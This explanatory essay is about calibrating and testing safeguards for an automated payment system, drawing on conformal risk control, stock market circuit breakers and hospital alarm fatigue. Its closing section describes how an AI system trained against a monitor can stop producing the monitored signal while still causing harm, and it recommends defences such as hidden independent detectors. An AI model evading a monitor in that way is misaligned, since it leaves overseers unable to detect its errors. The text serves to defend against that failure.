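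The costs determine which point on the curve is best. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score in which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and a hold earns nothing. The average score is:

*score = coverage × (1 − error rate − t)*

This matches the cost rule if *t* is L ÷ (C + L), which is 0.99 for the payments. At that value, any set of released payments with an error rate above 1% scores below zero, so the company would do better to hold them all.

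In Kota's test on prediction markets, releasing only unanimous answers held back 211 more answers than releasing every majority answer, and 89 of those were wrong. The stricter rule is worthwhile if an error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false hold. Requiring high confidence as well held back another 415 answers, of which 102 were wrong. This added requirement is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 3.1 times as harmful as a false hold.

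The second step prevented fewer errors per hold, which is typical. Chow found a general relation between errors and holds in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that under the best rule, the slope of the curve relating the two equals the threshold at every point. At a threshold of 25%, about a quarter of the next cases held are wrong. At 1%, only one in 100 is wrong, so preventing each further error requires about 99 false holds.

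### Learn then Test

A threshold may look safe on past cases only by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to account for this that doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how it works. Suppose the payment company also has a model that sorts invoices by department, where errors are easy to fix. The company wants at most 2% errors among the invoices that the model sorts alone, and accepts a 10% chance that the threshold it chooses will lead to a higher error rate. It has 1,000 past invoices whose correct departments are known and which were not used to train the model.

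1. The company lists the thresholds it would consider, from strictest to loosest, before looking at the results.
2. For each threshold, it counts the released invoices and the errors among them.
3. It calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 2%. This is the threshold's p-value, and a low one is evidence that the true rate is below 2%.
4. Starting with the strictest, it approves each threshold whose p-value is at most 10%, and stops at the first that fails.
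5. It uses the loosest approved threshold. If none passes, it doesn't let the model sort invoices alone.

| Threshold | Invoices released | Errors | Error rate | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| Loose | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 19% |

Given these invented results, the company would choose the medium threshold. The loose threshold had an observed error rate below 2%, but a threshold with a true error rate of 2% would produce a rate at least that low by chance about one time in five.

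Testing the thresholds in a fixed order lets each use the full 10%. If the company tested them all and took any that passed, it would have more chances to get a lucky result, so it would have to divide the 10% by three, and only the strict threshold would pass. The difference between the two methods can be much larger with hundreds of possible thresholds. The 10% is a real failure rate, as Angelopoulos and colleagues found in an image recognition experiment that used a more elaborate testing order. Their procedure broke its limits in about 10% of trials.

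A simpler method is to choose the loosest threshold that meets the target on past cases, perhaps with a small safety margin. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an example in which the error rate under one such existing method exceeds the target. As the threshold loosens, the observed error rate falls with each right answer and jumps with each wrong one, so the method can pick a point where the rate has dipped by chance. Their correction starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of cases.

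Their guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of past cases, so it is weaker than that of Learn then Test. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which also relies on an average guarantee, notes that the error rate in a particular test can exceed the target without violating the guarantee. A company that sets its threshold once and uses it for a year should care more about the chance that this threshold gives an error rate above the target than about the average.

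### When new cases differ from old ones

Learn then Test assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same source. A new type of fraud or a change of supplier breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a related method on data ordered by date or source to imitate gradual change. A fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 set-ups, while one that adjusted itself as results came in missed it in only one. But when the researchers set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, both versions failed in 14 of 16 runs. The model was wrong on at least 40% of the new cases, and the target was 10%. Adjustment also requires learning promptly which decisions were wrong, and the payment company often can't do that.

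The order of cases can raise a safeguard's error rate as much as their content can. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) arranged medical and maths questions in deliberately difficult orders. The Learn then Test method exceeded its error limit in 4 of 16 settings, and its error rate reached 31.8% in the worst. The study's own method never exceeded the limit, but it released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings.

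A model can respond differently to the same questions when the other checkers change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a model's set of possible answers included the right one 90% of the time when it worked alone, but 74% of the time after it saw other models agree on a wrong answer. Operators should therefore set thresholds with the checkers arranged exactly as they will be in use.

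*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that a small change can only slightly raise the share of all cases that the system both releases and gets wrong. If the change makes no event more than 3 percentage points more likely, that share can rise by at most 3 points. For a payment company with a target of 0.01%, a 3-point rise would still be disastrous.

A large change in the data may at least be visible. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applied models to data from a different environment. In all 12 combinations tested, the models had no answer that met their confidence threshold in 96% to 100% of cases, although this should have been rare. An operator can see such a jump at once without knowing which answers are right, so the share of decisions on hold is a good trip signal for a circuit breaker. After the breaker trips, someone should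 recalibrate the thresholds using new cases.

### Predicting which web page will win

An A/B test shows two versions of a web page to different visitors to find out which sells more. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked whether language models could predict the winner from screenshots. Squoosh, which sells such predictions, produced the study, though much of what the paper reports is unfavourable to the product.

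In most of the tests, the new version had won, so always choosing it would give a high accuracy without any skill. Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

On 159 tests, a panel of 16 votes from Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the real winners at a kappa of 0.214, and a panel from the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.178. When Dooskin counted only the tests on which both panels were unanimous, kappa rose to 0.39, but the panels made a joint prediction on just 34 tests (21%) and left 125 undecided.

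Dooskin marks this result as exploratory because the comparison was made after the votes were collected. A planned test of a simpler rule, unanimity within one panel, was discouraging. On 109 tests not used to choose the rule, the panel was unanimous on 33 and right on 25 of those (75.8%). But the new version had won 31 of the 33, so always choosing it would have been right 93.9% of the time. Given how often the panel chose each version, chance agreement was 78.0%, so kappa was −0.10. Thirty-three predictions are too few to confirm or refute the earlier result, and Dooskin estimates that a proper test needs at least 140.

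Coverage held up much better than accuracy. The panel was unanimous on 27.8% of tests in the original data and 30.3% in the new data, and its predictions matched those of an earlier run in all 31 cases that both runs decided. An operator who watched only coverage and consistency would have thought the check was working well.

The labels were also doubtful, because in 44% of the main benchmark's tests the recorded winner's lead could easily have been due to chance. A threshold set on such labels can reward models for sharing the opinions of whoever recorded the labels.

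### How much testing a breaker needs

A breaker that has never missed a fault may have had very few to catch. If it misses a share *m* of faults, the probability that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, an operator needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 faults without a miss. Learn then Test uses this calculation for a threshold with no errors. If the breaker misses one fault, the operator needs 473 faults in total to make the same claim.

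A good breaker can easily fail a test that requires it to catch 299 faults in a row. One that misses only 0.5% of faults has a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. An operator who wants a good breaker to pass reliably needs a larger test that allows a few misses.

At one serious fault a year, 299 faults would take about three centuries to occur, so engineers cause faults on purpose, usually in a copy of the system. This is called fault injection. The payment company could corrupt supplier records, crash the monitor or send the same batch twice. Each trial shows whether the breaker trips, how long it takes, and whether the halt blocks every route money can leave by. Engineers can repeat the trials after each software update, because the old results may no longer apply.

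The 1% figure applies only to the kinds of fault that the engineers inject. A breaker that catches every sudden fault and misses every gradual one would pass a test of 299 sudden faults, but it would miss 20% of real faults if one in five is gradual. Testing 299 small variations on one bad update also provides much less evidence than testing 299 different faults. Engineers should take test faults from past incidents at several companies and ask people who did not build the breaker to invent others.

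Fault injection reveals little about false halts, because these depend on unusual but harmless events in real work. An operator can look for false halts by running the breaker in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and records when it would have tripped but can't stop anything. A month without a recorded trip shows, with 95% confidence, only that false halts would happen less than about 36 times a year. Showing that they would happen less than once a year takes three years without a recorded trip. Replaying three years of old records could provide similar evidence in a few days, if the records contain everything the breaker measures and the business hasn't changed much.

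Shadow mode also suits checks on single decisions, because every payment goes out and the company eventually learns which ones were wrong. When a live check refuses a card transaction, nobody may ever find out whether the transaction was legitimate. But shadow mode lets errors through, and the payment company forgoes about $425,000 for each day its detector runs that way instead of holding payments. The company should keep any existing safeguard switched on and test only the new one in shadow mode.

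To learn what a halt does to the live system, which neither method shows, the company could trip the breaker on purpose at a quiet hour, with staff ready to restart the system. The drill would show whether the queue clears afterwards without duplicate payments. Even at the average payment rate, a ten-minute drill would hold about 700 payments and cost about $35,000.

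## How people, markets and models react to a safeguard

Past cases show how a threshold would have performed on decisions that people made without it. Once people know about the threshold, some of them change what they do, and the old records no longer predict its performance well. Suppose the payment company finds that holding every payment above $10,000 would have stopped 40 of last year's 50 frauds. Soon after it introduces the rule, fraudsters could start sending invoices for $9,900, and honest suppliers who dislike waiting could start splitting large invoices in two.

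A limit can also cause the halt that people are trying to avoid. Suppose a breaker stops all payments for the rest of the day once the total reaches 120,000. A busy day with 110,000 payments due shouldn't trip it. But if managers see the total climbing and bring forward 10,000 of the next day's payments so that the halt won't delay them, the total will reach 120,000 and the breaker will trip. Economists call the same behaviour in financial markets the magnet effect.

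### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt within minutes has a reason to sell at once, because nobody can sell during the halt. If many traders do this, the price falls faster and triggers the halt sooner, or triggers one that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Subrahmanyam. In that paper, traders who would otherwise have spread their trades over time make them early to be sure they go through.

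*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a mathematical model of a market. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism using two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can keep their debts under control by selling some shares whenever the price falls. The share price is roughly an average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth.

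Optimists cannot sell during a halt, and bad news could leave them unable to repay what they borrowed. They therefore have to sell their leveraged positions to the pessimists before the halt begins. This means the price at the halt has to match the pessimists' valuation, however little of the wealth the pessimists own.

Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and the pessimists at $90. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the share trades at about $99 in an open market, and a halt pulls it down to $90. If each group owns half, the price falls only from about $95 to $90. The breaker therefore adds more volatility when pessimists own little of the wealth, which surprised Chen and his co-authors.

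The optimists know this is coming, so they start selling before the price reaches the limit. The effect is almost zero far from the limit but generally grows as the price gets closer. A regulator who studies price records from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will trip, and may set the limit too tight.

The model leaves out panic, false rumours and broken trading systems, so it can measure the harm from a halt but not its possible benefits. In the draft, a halt also lasts until the end of the trading period, which is harsher than a 15-minute pause.

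Chen and his co-authors also looked for the effect in trading records from 2013 to 2020 for the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that they found volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the market approached its limit. This fits the model, but a market near its limit has already fallen a long way, and large falls tend to be volatile with or without a breaker. A comparison with similar falls in a market without a breaker would be more convincing.

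### Four days in China

The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% of its value in three months in 2015. In response, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% from the previous day's close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within 12 minutes of the opening. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that it reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended, so the market was open for about 14 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

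China's securities regulator said a "magnet effect" had sped up the stock market's falls but denied that the breaker was the main reason for them. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the limits were too low and too close together.

Traders had other reasons to sell. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news came out during the four days, but Shine reports a sharp fall in the Chinese currency, weak manufacturing figures and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

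Jian and colleagues compared periods with and without a breaker, using second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. With the breaker in force, sudden jumps in the futures price became more likely as the index approached a limit. In the period without one, the index also moved far enough to have tripped a breaker, but its distance from where the limit would have been had no significant effect on jumps. Traders' demand for immediate trades also rose before a halt, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. However, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall didn't change near the limit, so the result supports only one form of the magnet effect. The evidence also comes from a breaker that was in force for just four trading days.

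### Four halts in America

The American market-wide circuit breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The exchanges reviewed these halts with advisers from large trading firms, and *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the evidence doesn't support a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% limit. After each halt the S&P 500 fell further, to between 8.0% and 12.2% below the previous close, short of the 13% limit.

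This is reasonable evidence about the 13% limit, especially as the index came within a percentage point of it on 16 March and then reversed. It is weaker evidence about the 7% limit. The index fell by at least 6% on five days that month and reached 7% on four of them. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, because futures prices had already fallen sharply overnight. Traders had almost no time to rush to trade before those halts. Only the 18 March halt followed a slide during the day, which lasted about two hours.

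The exchanges' trade association, WFE, examined the trades and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The exchanges run these breakers, so they have an interest in the result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that after trading resumed, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose at first, but traders also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of the market malfunctioning before the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them.

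*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) has the largest sample, with 3,271 short trading interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading slowed and volatility fell as the trigger approached, which is the opposite of a magnet effect.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the Chinese breaker with two versions of the American one, including the version that tripped in October 1997.

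| | First limit | Next limit | What the next limit did | Time from reopening to the next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | about 4.5% | about 7% | Closed the market for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closed the market for the day | Under 7 minutes, then about 2 |
| United States, 2020 | 7% | 13% | Paused trading for 15 minutes | Never reached |

When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would end trading until the next day. In America in 2020, the next limit was about six points away, and reaching it would have stopped trading for another 15 minutes. Investors in the model fear being unable to trade, so they have much more reason to rush to sell in the Chinese case. The 1997 limits were also close together, and the Working Group's report notes that this and the early closure may have added to the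 selling after the first halt. Traders have even less to fear from short interruptions like those Clapham studied than from the American halts.

The limits also need to suit the market's usual movements. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the price will fall by 5% or more about once every 44 trading days. With a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 7% would almost never happen by chance. Chen recommends wider limits in markets that are normally volatile, such as China's. In the United States, the S&P 500 has fallen 7% or more during a day only 16 times since 1962.

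Another remedy is to change the trip signal. Chen suggests looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading, because a large price fall may be a sensible response to bad news. In the theoretical model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by price.

The payment company can reduce the incentive to rush by making a halt less disruptive for the people it affects. If the company clears the queue in order of due date, a manager gains nothing by submitting a payment early. If it clears the queue in order of arrival, every rumour of a halt will produce a surge of early payments.

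### Alarm fatigue

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood pressure crosses a limit. Staff who hear too many alarms become less responsive to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. An alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average at the two busier hospitals and every two minutes at the rural one. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds for a low-severity one.

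Hospital staff took longer to respond when there were more alarms. For low-severity alarms, every 4.8 more alarms an hour went with one extra second of response time, while for high-severity alarms it took 128 more. At those rates, going from the rural hospital's 30 alarms an hour to the busier hospitals' 120 would add about 19 seconds to the response time for a low-severity alarm and less than a second for a high-severity one. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms and let the others wait. But busy hours bring more work as well as more alarms, so the alarms may not have caused all of the delay. Confirming an alarm also doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

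Estimates of how many hospital alarms are false vary widely. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* cites a figure of up to 85% in intensive care, and a children's hospital where 95% of 5,300 daily alarms were false, leaving about 265 real ones. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% were false. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The higher estimates count any alarm that required no treatment, even if the monitor had measured the patient correctly. This broader definition is more useful for alarm fatigue, because a nurse who finds nothing to do at the bedside has made a wasted trip either way.

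In one survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led people to silence or ignore alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Somebody had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The staff resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was poor.

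### From false halts to a disabled safeguard

The payment company's clerks are in a similar position. More than 91% of the payments in their queue are fine, so a clerk who approves everything without looking will be right nine times out of ten and finish early. If the 999 false halts a day make the clerks careless enough to approve 5 of the 95 wrong payments in the queue, the company loses another $25,000, or about $25 per false halt. The cost rule should include this $25, which raises the threshold for holding a payment from 1% to about 1.5%.

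Managers may raise a breaker's limit for the same reason. Suppose the breaker is set to trip when 5% of payments are flagged, and harmless invoices have tripped it at three month-ends in a row. Someone raises the limit to 12%, and the false halts end. But the bad database update causes only 10.4% of payments to be flagged, so the breaker would no longer detect it, and the company would lose about $35,000 a minute until a person noticed. Nothing would look wrong before then, because the breaker wouldn't trip, just as it doesn't when payments are normal.

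A separate limit for month-ends would have removed the false halts without weakening the breaker on other days. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* likewise names limits that don't fit the patient's condition as the main cause of false alarms. Staff also need an approved way to change a limit, or they will find an informal one. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, asks them for policies on disabling alarms and changing alarm settings, according to *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*. The payment company could require a second person to approve any change, and automatically restore the old limit after a day unless someone renews the change.

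### When people check less because a safeguard exists

A safeguard that works well can also make people careless. Suppose the company's staff used to catch half of all mistakes when they entered invoices, which left 100 wrong payments a day. Once they know about the detector, they stop checking, so 200 wrong payments reach it. It misses 5% of them, so 10 get through instead of the 5 that would have if staff had kept checking. The company still loses far less than it would without a detector. But if the detector caught only 40% of wrong payments, 120 would get through, more than before the company installed it.

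Two safeguards can also depend on each other. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Uber had disabled the self-driving system's emergency braking to avoid erratic driving and relied on the employee behind the wheel to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The board's final report listed Uber's failure to deal with "automation complacency" among the contributing causes.

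An agreement check makes the same mistake more likely if clerks see that three models have approved a payment before they review it themselves. The company could hide the models' verdicts until the clerk has decided. It could also add a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue each week and record how many the clerks catch. This measures whether clerks are still checking, and gives them more errors to find in a dull job.

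### Halts caused on purpose

Anyone who can influence a trip signal can stop the system. Suppose the company's breaker trips when more than 5% of the last 1,000 payments are flagged. About 11 are normally flagged, so a hostile supplier could trip the breaker by submitting only about 40 strange-looking invoices within 14 minutes. A two-hour false halt would again cost the company about $417,000.

The company can limit the damage by giving each group of suppliers its own breaker. With 50 equal groups, a two-hour halt of one group costs about $8,300. But each breaker receives only about 1.4 payments a minute, and if a bad update affected every group, each CUSUM test would need its own 120 payments to detect it. About 600 payments would go astray, at a cost of $3 million instead of $60,000. So the company also needs a system-wide breaker, which could count at most one flag per established supplier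 so that no single supplier could trip it.

A second signal that outsiders can't easily influence can confirm the alarm before the system stops completely. When the breaker's limit is crossed, the system could slow to a tenth of its normal speed while a clerk compares ten flagged payments with the suppliers' contracts. During the bad update, about nine of the ten would have the wrong account number. If someone had caused the alarm with odd but correctly addressed invoices, nearly all would match. The check takes five minutes and costs about $17,000 in misdirected payments if the fault is real.

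The American stock exchanges get some of this protection from the signal they use. Their market-wide breaker trips only after a large fall in an index of 500 companies, which is much harder to cause than a fall in one share. The Working Group preferred an index because a temporary surge of orders can distort the price of a single traded product. The group was worried about accidental halts, but the same reasoning applies to deliberate ones.

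The once-a-day rule for the 7% and 13% halts also prevents anyone from using them to stop the market repeatedly. Such a strict limit would be dangerous for the payment company, because a thief could trip the breaker on purpose and then steal money while it could not trip again. After a second unexplained halt in a day, the company could instead process only two payments a minute, the number one clerk can check, until someone finds out who or what is causing the alarms.

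### Models trained against a monitor

A system optimised against a monitor may stop producing the signal the monitor tracks, even if it still causes the harm. Developers should therefore keep the safeguard's signal out of the training objective. The payment company shouldn't reward its AI system for avoiding flags. Nor should it choose between versions of the system based on which sets off fewer alarms, because doing so repeatedly also favours versions that the detector can't read.

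The company still has to train the system to make fewer mistakes. It can use wrong payments that suppliers reported or that auditors found in random samples. Errors found only because the detector flagged them are less suitable, because training on them teaches the system mainly about mistakes the detector already catches.

Operators should also retest the safeguard after every model update. Suppose the share of flagged payments falls from 1.1% to 0.6% after an update. The new version may be making fewer unusual payments, or the detector may have become worse at recognising the model's mistakes. To check the detector, the company can cause the same 200 faults in a test copy before and after the update. If the detector catches 190 the first time but only 140 the second, it has lost sensitivity, and the company should repair it before releasing the update.

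A second detector, built differently and hidden from the people who train the system, gives an additional warning. If its alarms continue at the old rate while the main detector's fall, someone should examine the payments that only the second detector flags. The company would have to avoid using those results to adjust the system, because the second detector would soon stop being an independent check and the company would need a third.
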